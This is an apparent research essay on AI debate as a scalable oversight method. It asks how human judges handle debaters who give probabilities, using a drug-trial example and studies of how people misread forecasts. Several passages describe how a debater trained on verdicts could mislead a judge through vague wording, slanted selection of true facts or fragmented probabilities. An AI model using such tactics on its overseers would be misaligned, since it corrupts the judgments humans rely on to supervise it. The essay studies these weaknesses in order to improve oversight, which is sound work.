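# Can human judges decide debates when the true answer is a probability?

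## Debate, its judge, and answers that are probabilities

Debate is a proposed method for overseeing AI systems that know more than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, usually a person, who knows less about it than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Debate belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how a weak overseer can check a stronger system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*, when dialogue systems were still far below human level, and it remains one of the main candidates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) motivates it with the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project, which even an expert would find very hard to check directly.

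### How a debate runs

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer (the two answers may agree). They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". The debate is zero-sum. Its purpose is to produce a good training signal, so after training the system can answer without debating. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate used this way helps a weak judge give better reward labels to a stronger model's answers. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. The human judges' habits, good or bad, would then affect many verdicts that no human has reviewed.

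In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, not a full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope the game's equilibrium (the point at which neither debater gains by changing strategy) is for both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

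In the mathematical case, a simple algorithm *H* replaces the human judge. *H* must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It reads a statement and returns one bit, true or false, which matters here because this report concerns answers that are probabilities. Alone, *H* can settle only easy questions. If one debater may supply a supporting argument *x*, *H* can settle any question of the form "is there an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is true?", which covers the problems whose solutions are easy to check. An opponent who may reply with any *y* extends the form to "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true?" Each further turn adds another layer. With polynomially many turns, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a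 polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, not a forecast of how real debaters will perform.

To learn whether the opponent in a debate helps the judge, experimenters need a version without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, with no opposing expert. They made the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time, so that the judge could not succeed just by trusting the consultant. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference between human and AI judges stated in its title. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that everyday chatbot use has the same structure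 as consultancy, with one model and one person who must decide whether to accept its answer.

Michael and colleagues took their questions from short stories that the judge had not read, each with one correct option and one wrong one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019, used physics puzzles. One of their criteria for a good puzzle was that, for someone who understands it, "there is clearly one right answer", and they had trouble with puzzles that turned out to be underspecified. Questions with one right answer are useful because researchers need an answer key to count the judge's mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions instead, on the ground that a training method should work on those too. Forecasting questions have an answer key, but it arrives late, and it records what happened rather than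 the probability that the debaters should have given.

### When the best answer is 70%

Pelacarsen is a drug that lowers Lp(a), a protein particle in the blood. Its seven-year phase 3 trial (the large confirmatory stage before approval) enrolled more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease. In a hypothetical debate before the results came out, debater A gives a 70% probability that the drug will protect these patients' hearts, and debater B gives 40%. The drug cut Lp(a) by 78% on average, but *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (American Heart Association, 2026) described cardiovascular outcomes as "unexpectedly neutral". *Novartis, Ionis drug failure spurs questions about an emerging class* (Fidler, 2026) also reported the result as a surprise.

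This debate involves three quantities. The outcome is what happened, which was that the drug did not protect the heart, and a scorer writes it as 0. The stated numbers are A's 70% and B's 40%. The target probability is the number that the debaters' evidence best supported at the time of the debate, and it is the answer the judge should have reached. If it was 70%, A was right even though the trial failed, because events with a probability of 70% fail to happen three times in ten. The trial would look exactly the same if the target probability was 40% and B was right. The commentators' surprise suggests that many informed people had hoped for better, but it does not show that they had misread the evidence.

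Irving and colleagues remark in an aside that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin shows heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debaters face the same problem when a drug trial is unfinished on the day of the debate. They can still argue over the evidence, such as earlier trials, or how far a change in a blood measurement usually translates into fewer heart attacks. So the question has to change from "will the drug work?" to "how probable is it, on this evidence, that the drug will work?"

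The judges in Michael and colleagues' study also gave probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for the other. These were credences, or degrees of belief, about an answer already settled by the story, so a perfect debate would raise the judge's credence in the correct option to 100%. For pelacarsen, the correct answer is itself 70%, and a perfect debate would leave the judge there. A judge who ended at 95% would have made a mistake, even if the drug later succeeded.

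### What could make a probability true

A judge can find the right probability only if there is a standard for what counts as right. At least four standards are possible, and they suit different questions.

Sometimes a known mechanism fixes the chance of an outcome. Statisticians and philosophers usually cite dice, roulette wheels, shuffled cards and the decay of atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the propensity view, on which a probability is the physical tendency of a set-up to produce a result. Karl Popper, who developed this view, had in mind statements like "the probability that this radium atom decays in 1600 years is 1/2". A debate about the chance of winning a lottery therefore has a fixed answer, which is a fraction. Organisers of a drug trial introduce this kind of chance when they randomly allocate patients to treatments.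 Whether the drug works is more like the result of a coin toss when the coin has landed under somebody's hand, already settled but unknown.

A probability may also be a frequency in a reference class, the set of similar cases to which the forecaster assigns the event. This reading suits insurance, routine medical risk and daily weather, where there are many records of similar cases. But an event can belong to several classes with different frequencies, which philosophers call the reference class problem. According to *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer*, about two in five drugs that reach phase 3 fail to win approval. That gives debater A a base rate near 60%, although approval is not quite the same event as a successful trial. For cell and gene therapies, *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* puts the chance of approval from phase 3 at 44.1%. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018),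 in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, broke success rates down by disease, phase, type of sponsor and use of biomarkers, and any one drug belongs to a class under each of these headings. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) documents the problem in medicine, where equally valid prediction methods can give the same patient very different risks.

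Some frequentists have concluded that single cases have no probability. Richard von Mises held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that this ignores the problem instead of solving it. It adds that the phrase would also be meaningless for a million people under von Mises's theory, which requires infinite sequences. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the problem in its metaphysical form affects theories in which each event has one true probability, but not an account that treats probabilities as the predictions of models, because that account doesn't assume one true probability exists.

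On the evidential reading, a probability measures how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. This is what "target probability" means here, and it suits one-off questions, such as who committed a crime or whether a new kind of drug will work. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends evidential probabilities but declines to give any procedure for measuring them, which sceptics find unsatisfying. Frank Ramsey had already objected to logical probability, a closely related idea, because he could not perceive the supposed relations between evidence and conclusion and other people disagreed about them. Philosophers also disagree about whether a body of evidence permits exactly one rational credence or several. If it permits several, then 70% and 65% may both be rational, and the judge's target is a range without sharp limits. The 30-point gap between A and B would probably still be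 worth debating.

Finally, "70%" can mean the share of some group who would say yes. That share may be what the asker wants to know if the question is whether readers would find a joke offensive, but it is the wrong quantity for a clinical trial. If every cardiologist put pelacarsen's chances at 70%, all of them would say that success was more likely than failure, so the share saying yes would be 100%. People do confuse the two quantities. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) mentions a radio commentator who explained a climate panel's 95% probability as meaning that 95% of scientists agreed.

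The statistician David Spiegelhalter rejects the search for a true number in nearly all of these cases. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, he notes that a thermometer can check a temperature forecast, but no "probability-ometer" can check a 70% chance of rain. He excepts randomising devices, gas molecules and genetic inheritance, and leaves the quantum world aside. Everywhere else, he argues, a probability is a judgment built on assumptions, not an estimate of anything in the world. His position descends from Bruno de Finetti's slogan that probability does not exist. Costa (2026) stresses in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* that de Finetti denied only that probability is an objective property of things. Andrew Gelman, also a statistician, replied to Spiegelhalter in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025) that straight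 lines don't exist in that sense either, and that probability is no more suspect than other mathematical models.

I think debate can withstand this criticism on the critics' own terms, because the target need not be a physical property.

The evidence only needs to favour some numbers over others clearly enough for a judge to tell 70% from 40%. Dawid similarly concludes that individual risk remains "highly problematic at a deep philosophical level" but is usable in practice, so long as one remembers that its value is relative to a stated body of information. De Finetti supplied part of the justification. A series of events is exchangeable for a person if the probability they give to any sequence of results does not depend on the order of the results. De Finetti proved that such a person should reason as though each event had the same unknown chance. But debaters bring new information, which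 can destroy exchangeability. When B points out that pelacarsen differs from most phase 3 drugs, B gives the judge a reason to stop treating its outcome as exchangeable with theirs.

### Scoring a number against what happened

Because nobody can observe the target probability, all checking goes through outcomes, and the checking has its own vocabulary.

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, traditionally measured by the price a person considers fair for a bet. A judge with a credence of 0.7 that the drug works would consider 70 cents (0.7 × $1) the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if it does.

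Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster says 70% on 200 occasions and the event happens on 140 of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level, because 140 / 200 = 0.70. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. A calibrated forecaster can still know little. For example, a forecaster who gave every phase 3 drug the same 60% could be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between drugs. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues, relatedly, that inferring what one member's risk score means from a fact about the group needs a justification, which people who make that inference have not given.

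Calibration can still expose a bad forecaster. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that although nobody can measure an individual probability, a model must be wrong if its average prediction for a large class misses the observed average. Vovk's *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) adds Jeffreys's law, under which two successful forecasters must make similar forecasts. If A and B kept disagreeing by 30 points over hundreds of trials, the results would eventually discredit at least one of them, though a single trial might not.

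The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. For the failed trial, A's 70% scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and B's 40% scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16. B gets the better score even if 70% was the correct probability.

| Stated number | Score if the drug works | Score if it fails | Expected score if the target is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
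| A: 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| B: 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The last column shows why forecasters use the rule anyway. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. For someone who believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. With a belief of 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a report of 100%. Plain distance from the outcome, without the square, is not a proper rule. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the honest report but only 0.30 for a report of 100%, so it rewards exaggeration. Michael and colleagues graded their judges with a logarithmic rule, which is also proper. Under that rule, a judge who put 70% on the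 correct answer scores log₂ 0.7, about −0.51, and one who put 30% on it scores about −1.74.

### Where the judge could fail

Irving and colleagues recognized early that their debate design would have trouble with uncertain arguments. Normally a debater wins by refuting a single point. That rule doesn't suit an argument that combines several weak pieces of evidence, because the debater making it already admits that each piece is weak. They proposed that debaters attach a level of confidence to each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if its confidence was overstated. They didn't claim that this would work, and wrote that experiments were needed first because "probabilistic arguments are often difficult for humans to judge". They also worry that a debater may be unable to combine different lines of evidence correctly before a judge who doesn't understand how probabilistic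 reasoning works. They want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, but warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. A debater who answers 50% to every hard question would be using that strategy.

A judge of the pelacarsen debate could misread "70%" as a promise that the drug will work, or as the share of cardiologists who expect it to. The arguments could also mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate may verify the right proposition and still leave the judge with a slanted interpretation of the evidence. Probabilities are especially vulnerable to this because a selection of true facts can change them a lot. Agreement among experts can mislead too, since Dawid points out that when several experts draw on different information, the correct combined probability typically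 differs from each expert's own figure, even if they all gave the same one.

In the original game, the judge only picks a winner, so a judge who thinks the right number is 58% must somehow turn that into a win for A's 70% or B's 40%. A judge who treats the debate as a yes-or-no question may simply reward whichever debater was on the side of "yes".

The outcome becomes known only after the debate, possibly years later. A judge who then sees that the trial failed may decide that B argued better, because B gave the lower number, and that A deserves less trust next time. If the evidence supported 70%, the judge would be wrong, and training that rewarded B on that basis would teach both debaters to be less accurate.

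## How people read a stated probability

A judge who has to choose between A's 70% and B's 40% must first understand what the two numbers refer to. Most research on this concerns chance-of-rain forecasts, because they are the single-event probabilities people meet most often. American mass media have carried them since 1965, so the public has had plenty of practice reading them.

### A 30% chance of rain

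In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Respondents chose among rain for 30% of the time, rain in 30% of the region, and rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these: when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer. In the European cities a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was 30% of the time. When asked which of the three readings was worst, the Europeans most often picked the correct one, which a respondent in Milan called "most absurd".

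If the number is the share of the day or of the region that will get rain, then it will certainly rain tomorrow, and the number describes only how long or over how much of the region. Some people in Amsterdam thought that it described the amount of rain. A judge could easily make the same kind of mistake about pelacarsen, taking "a 70% chance that the drug protects patients' hearts" to mean that it protects 70% of patients or prevents 70% of heart attacks. The judge would then believe that A and B both expect the drug to work and disagree only about how well. A few respondents in New York and Berlin thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain. A judge could similarly take 70% to be the share of cardiologists who expect the drug to work.

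Such misunderstandings can go unnoticed for a long time. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He started describing the risk as a number of patients out of ten, which seemed to make people less anxious. Only then did he wonder how patients had understood the percentage and discover the mistake.

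*Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) tested separately whether people understood the event being forecast and the probability given for it. The questionnaire was answered by 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. Only 39% knew that the American forecast refers to rain at any one particular point, such as the respondent's house. Another 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the forecast area. More of them understood the probability. For a 20% forecast, 65% chose the correct answer, that the odds against rain are 8 to 2, and a further 21% chose "exactly 2 times" in 10, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". For an 80% forecast, 90% were right.

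Murphy and colleagues concluded that people understand the probabilities but misidentify the event they refer to. The 90% figure supports this less than it seems to, because on half of the questionnaires the correct meaning of "a precipitation probability forecast of 80%" was "an 80% chance of precipitation", and a respondent could match the two phrases without understanding either. The question about 20% was a better test, and most people answered it correctly.

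Gigerenzer and colleagues agree with Murphy that the number is not the main problem, since most of their respondents could restate it correctly as 3 in 10 or as odds. But they disagree with Murphy about what information is missing. Murphy had earlier treated a forecast as a statement about one unique situation. On that view, a 30% chance of rain means that the forecaster would value three dollars for certain the same as ten dollars if it rains. Gigerenzer and colleagues object that people judge forecasters' accuracy over a whole class of days, and that the public needs to know which class. A judge in a debate needs to know both exactly what has to happen for the answer to be yes and which similar cases the number is based on.

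### When the debaters use different reference classes

Suppose two debaters argue about whether it will rain tomorrow. A says 60%, meaning rain somewhere in the city, and B says 30%, meaning rain at the judge's house. If rain typically covers half the city when it comes, A's 60% implies a chance of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 at the house, which is B's number. The debaters agree about the weather and differ only in what they mean by "rain tomorrow". A judge who mistakes this for a disagreement about the weather would be rewarding a choice of words by ruling for either of them.

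Matching numbers can be just as misleading. If both debaters say there is a 30% chance of rain, but A means somewhere in the city and B means at the house, then on the same assumption B thinks rain somewhere in the city is twice as likely as A does. A judge who compares only the numbers has no reason to ask what each debater means.

In the pelacarsen debate, A's 70% might be the probability that the drug prevents some heart attacks, and B's 40% might be the probability that the trial shows a statistically significant benefit. A trial can miss a small but real benefit, so both numbers could be right.

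Some arguments about reference classes are about evidence rather than wording. A and B may agree on the event, a significant benefit in this trial, and still disagree over which earlier trials are informative. A might start from all phase 3 drugs, and B from drugs that improve a blood measurement without a proven effect on heart attacks. Settling this disagreement is part of the judge's job. It sounds like a dispute about wording, because in both cases each debater talks about "cases like this one". The judge can tell the two apart by getting both debaters to name the same event and seeing whether they still disagree, though a debater who is losing on the evidence has a motive to keep the event vague.

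### A probability heard as yes or no

A person can know exactly which event a forecast concerns and still misread the number. Konold (1983), in *Conceptions of probability*, interviewed 16 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts as they thought aloud about questions of chance. Some of them reasoned in a way that Konold (1989), in *Informal conceptions of probability*, calls the outcome approach. People who reason this way take a question about probability as a request to predict, yes or no, what will happen on one occasion. They compare the stated number with three fixed points: 100% means yes, 0% means no and 50% means "I don't know". A number such as 70% is far enough above 50% to count as a yes, perhaps with some allowance for error.

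One student said of a 70% chance of rain, "I take that as fact". Another compared 70% to a C grade and called it "a positive number". The students did not treat 50% as a forecast. One said anyone could look up at a cloudy sky and say 50%, and another said a forecaster who said 50/50 wouldn't really know what he was talking about.

Konold also told the students about a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days. It rained on seven of them, as a calibrated forecaster would expect. Three students recognised this, but nine called the forecaster only "pretty accurate". Konold asked eight of those nine what the forecaster should have said for the three dry days, and all eight wanted a lower number, usually one below 50%. They had evidently taken each 70% forecast as a prediction that it would rain, so they counted the three dry days as mistakes.

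In another task, Konold asked students which side of an irregular six-sided bone was most likely to land upright, and whether rolling it more times would help them decide. One student thought that rolling it and recording the results was the only way to be sure. Another doubted that any number of rolls would help, and found the question hard to answer just by looking. Konold explains that people who use the outcome approach look for what would cause a result and take little interest in how often it occurs. A judge who reasons this way might see little point in a debater citing the approval rate of phase 3 drugs.

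It can be reasonable to turn a probability into a decision. Konold points out that someone with a good grasp of probability also takes an umbrella on hearing a 70% chance of rain. That person still knows that about three in ten such days stay dry, whereas a person who uses the outcome approach has replaced the number with the decision. It is hard to say how common the outcome approach is, because Konold had 16 volunteers and most of them mixed it with ideas from statistics courses. The Oregon questionnaire offers a rough check. Its possible meanings for a 20% forecast included "Precipitation will not occur" and "The forecaster has no idea whether or not precipitation will occur", and at most 11 of the 79 respondents (14%) chose one of these two. Few people, therefore, pick a yes-or-no reading when a better one is printed beside it. But Konold's volunteers had no such list, and a judge reading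 a debate normally doesn't have one either.

The psychologists Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen found in *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* (2001) that lay people prefer high probabilities because they come closer to a definite prediction. It is reasonable to prefer forecasters who can give well-founded high probabilities across many events, because those probabilities carry more information. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, against 0.21 at 70% and 0.25 at 50%. But two debaters are discussing the same event. If its target probability is 70%, the debater who says 90% has no extra information, and a judge with this preference would reward overstatement.

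Two debaters who give 70% and 95% disagree more than two who give 45% and 55%, but a judge who hears only yes or no will think that the first two agree and the second two contradict each other. The gap is 25 points in the first debate and 10 in the second. If one number in each pair is the target, a judge who adopts the other adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the expected Brier score in the first debate and 0.10² = 0.01 in the second. Moving someone from 70% to 95% takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds on the event by about eight, compared with a factor of only 1.5 for moving someone from 45% to 55%.

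One of Konold's students said that a 55% chance of rain would leave them at about 50/50. A judge who thinks this way would conclude that both debaters in the 45/55 debate were guessing, even though a number near 50% may be the best estimate the evidence allows.

A judge who reads probabilities as yes-or-no answers will take A's 70% for pelacarsen to mean "it will work" and B's 40% to mean "it won't", or perhaps "I don't know". The judge then looks for proof that the drug works or that it doesn't, though neither debater claimed to have any. A debater who admits the weak points in the case for the drug will seem to be conceding.

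### Words in place of numbers

Debaters write in ordinary sentences and will probably express much of their uncertainty in words such as "likely" or "possible". People rarely give numerical probabilities unprompted. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) showed 114 British adults charts of how long computer batteries last and how much jeans shrink, and asked them to complete sentences with a probability and a value of their own choice. Only one of the 163 usable sentences contained a numerical probability. But people like to receive numbers. Two-thirds of the respondents in Oregon found a numerical forecast more useful than the alternatives.

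Readers can roughly translate common probability words into numbers. "Likely" suggests 60% to 80%, and "certain" suggests 90% or more. Other phrases have hardly any fixed meaning. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed 1,700 people and found that most respondents' estimates for "a real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%. If one debater calls success a real possibility and the other replies that failure is a real possibility, they may hold the same view.

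People also systematically use "possible" for outcomes less likely than the word suggests to hearers. When people see a distribution of results and complete a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last for ... hours", they tend to choose a value at the top end, which occurs in only 5–10% of cases. People who hear that something is "possible" typically take it to have a chance of about 50%. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier climate study in which the same participants called a sea-level rise of 45 cm possible when it had a frequency of 10%, and then put its probability at 50%. Skill with numbers made no difference to the preference for extreme values.

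Speakers also choose which value to mention based on their listener. In another earlier experiment, participants mentioned the highest possible rent when talking to someone thinking of renting out a flat, and the lowest when talking to someone looking for one. Debaters whose reward depends on the judge could learn to do this very well. A debater who believes there is a 5% chance that pelacarsen cuts heart attacks by 40% might write that it "could possibly" do so. The judge would take this to mean a chance of about 50%, and the opponent would have no false statement to refute.

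The gap depends on the wording. When Juanchich and colleagues let participants choose their own expression, only about 15% of the statements were about extreme values, and most were about the most frequent result. But participants still overestimated how often that result would occur.

A verbal probability conveys a direction as well as a rough level, because it draws attention either to the event happening or to it not happening. In an example from Teigen (2025), *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, people used a $1,000 prize to complete both a statement about what was "possible" and one about what was "almost impossible". The first phrase draws attention to winning and the second to not winning. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, cites a finding by Teigen and Brun that phrases with opposite directions lead to different judgments even when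 people give them the same numerical value. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), the field's own terms also differ in what they draw attention to, since "probability" usually points to one particular outcome and "uncertainty" suggests several. A judge inclined to hear yes or no could therefore take "there is some chance that it works" for a yes and "it is not certain to work" for a no, even if both debaters mean 50%.

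### How much of this is the wording's fault

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people misread these forecasts because nobody told them what the numbers meant. The Dutch meteorological institute's website explained a chance of 30–70% as "possible" and, in the next column, as rain "in some places", which taught readers that the percentage was the share of the region where it would rain. One of the institute's meteorologists admitted that colleagues were confused too. German newspapers and radio stations that gave the percentages rarely explained them. A meteorologist in Italy said that journalists there turned them into "it will rain or it will not rain". People can't learn much from exposure to forecasts under these conditions. Those who had lived with probability forecasts for a larger part of their lives chose the correct reading more often, but the correlation was only 0.2.

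The wording of researchers' questions may have understated how well people understand a stated probability. Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, suspected that respondents avoided the correct answer, rain on "30% of the days like tomorrow", because the phrase is awkward. In their first study, 92 Americans rated it the least correct of five possible meanings and the hardest to understand and imagine. In the second, 114 Americans saw a different correct option, rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", which refers to the set of computer simulations behind a forecast. Among those who picked one of the listed meanings, 67% picked the correct one, compared with 53% in an earlier survey that used the awkward phrase. When asked separately what was uncertain, 73% correctly answered that it might not rain at all.

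The improvement is probably real but smaller than it appears. In a pilot study with 121 people, 29% took the new wording to refer to a number of forecasters. The main study didn't offer "30% of the meteorologists" as an option, so some respondents who made that mistake may have chosen the correct answer instead. The 53% also came from a different survey, not from a control group. About a quarter of the respondents still thought that rain was certain and that only its place or duration was in doubt. Juanchich and Sirota note that earlier attempts to fix the problem by explaining the reference class had achieved little.

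Even so, wording looks like the main cause of mistakes about the event. People's answers change too easily with the phrasing to reflect firm beliefs. In a survey by Morss and colleagues, cited by Juanchich and Sirota, 29% chose the correct meaning in one version of the question and 19% in another, but only 7% did so in both. The mistakes also have little effect on what people do. In the five cities, people who understood the forecast would take an umbrella at an average probability of 56%, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to the region. This is less reassuring for a judge, who has to get the number right.

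This defence doesn't explain the yes-or-no reading. Konold's students knew that the event was rain tomorrow, and defining the reference class would not have told them that 70% doesn't mean yes. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the cognitive psychologist Susan Joslyn suggests a different cause, which is that some people commit to one outcome and then treat it as certain. If she is right, A and B could agree on a precise definition of success for pelacarsen, including the size of the benefit and the date of measurement, and the judge might still take A to be promising that the drug will work.

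## How judges weigh arguments built from uncertain evidence

Even if the judge knows exactly what A's 70% for pelacarsen refers to, the judge still has to decide whether A's arguments support that number. Most of those arguments will be weak on their own, such as a result from a small early trial, a pattern in genetic data, or the record of a similar drug. B can find something wrong with almost any of them.

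### One flaw and ten clues

Under the one-flaw rule in Irving and colleagues' design, refuting a single point is enough to win, whereas human debating competitions penalise a debater who leaves an argument unanswered. The rule keeps debates short, as their example of counting primes shows. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it in two, Bob picks the part with the wrong count, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check without seeing most of the count.

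A chain of deductions has a similar structure. If a conclusion needs ten steps and the sixth fails, the other nine don't establish it.

Evidence for a probability usually accumulates. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that pelacarsen works, and debater A offers ten clues, each 1.3 times as likely to turn up if the drug works as if it doesn't. Suppose the clues are also independent, meaning that someone who knew whether the drug works could learn nothing about one clue from the others. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the judge multiplies the odds by 1.3 for each clue. After ten clues, the odds are 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%.

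B now shows that one clue is worthless. The remaining nine give odds of 1.3⁹, or about 10.6 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. A judge who applies the one-flaw rule throws out the whole argument and goes back to 50%, a drop of 43 points when the refutation justified a drop of two. B would have to refute seven of the ten clues to bring the correct probability down to 69%.

| What the judge should believe about A's ten clues | Odds that the drug works | Probability |
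|---|---|---|
| All ten hold and are independent | 13.8 to 1 | 93% |
| One is worthless | 10.6 to 1 | 91% |
| Seven are worthless | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| All ten hold, but the starting probability was 10% | 1.5 to 1 | 61% |
| All ten rest on one source | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |

B should focus on the last two rows. If all ten clues describe one lucky result in one early trial, A has counted a single clue ten times, and the right answer is 57%. B can establish this without disputing any of the ten facts. B can also challenge the starting probability. If drugs like this one succeed one time in ten rather than one in two, the same ten clues raise the probability to only 61%. Useful disputes about a probability are therefore often about independence and base rates, and a judge waiting for a debater to expose a false statement may not notice that these disputes matter.

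Stating a level of confidence for each point, as Irving and colleagues suggest, doesn't solve the problem of independence. A can honestly give each clue its value of 1.3 and still exaggerate their combined strength by multiplying them as if they were independent. A would also have to state how much the clues depend on one another.

They also worried that judges would find the one-flaw rule unintuitive. A judge might keep believing a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that a weaker point was misleading. That would be a mistake if the points were steps in a proof, but it may be right if they are separate clues. The exception is when A has misrepresented a clue on purpose. The judge probably has only A's word for some of the other nine, and catching A in a lie is a good reason to trust all of them less.

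### Adding up small probabilities

Few judges will multiply odds in their heads. One shortcut is to average the probabilities that each clue suggests on its own. Suppose each of ten clues alone would move a judge from 50% to 57%. The average is still 57%, which is correct if all ten clues share a source but far too low if they are independent.

Psychologists have studied a related mistake called the "unlikelihood effect". In 2023 Karmarkar and Kupor told some people that they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from the bite of one kind of flea. They told others that the infection could come from any of seven kinds, with an 8% chance from one, 10% from another and so on, for the same total of 58%. The second group thought infection less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor found the same pattern in 13 experiments, and proposed that a list of small numbers makes people think "unlikely" thoughts.

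Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed those experiments and found that a minority of people had produced much of the effect. In the flea experiment, most of those who saw the seven percentages still answered near 58%, but a small group gave very low answers. Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated the experiment and asked 192 people to explain their answers. The effect was absent among those who mentioned the 58% and large (1.17 standard deviations) among those who didn't. Some had averaged the seven percentages instead of adding them. The explanations came after the judgments, so people may have invented them to fit, but later experiments that changed the materials supported them. A pie chart cut the effect from 0.70 standard deviations to 0.23, and a practice sum about car ownership removed it.

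Misreading doesn't fully explain the effect, though. In a scenario with 21 routes to the same harm, the second group wasn't told that the total was 96%, and a pie chart only reduced the effect from 1.39 to 0.87 standard deviations. Only eight people in that group could give the exact total afterwards. With just two routes, of 46% and 40%, a practice sum more than halved the effect but didn't remove it.

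Debaters will argue about the separate ways an event could happen, as well as about clues to whether it will. The chances of separate ways add up, whereas independent clues multiply the odds. B might list seven separate ways the pelacarsen trial could fail, with chances that total 58%, and leave some judges less worried than if B had just said "58%". A careful debater would state the total and repeat it at the end.

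The flea errors came mostly from a few people with extreme answers. If several judges hear the same debate, a few such answers will shift the average of their credences but hardly move the median. The median wouldn't help with the 21 routes, where most people had lost track of the total.

Spelling out the cases an event includes can make people think it more likely or less likely. Earlier research had found that it raises their estimates, but Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, showed in six studies that it can often lower them, especially when the details already come easily to mind. They suggest that the extra detail makes the event harder to think about, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. A human advocate might not know which effect a given list will have, but a debater trained on thousands of verdicts could find out.

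### A number beside a story

Debaters will present percentages alongside an account of the evidence, and the account may influence the judge more than the percentages do.

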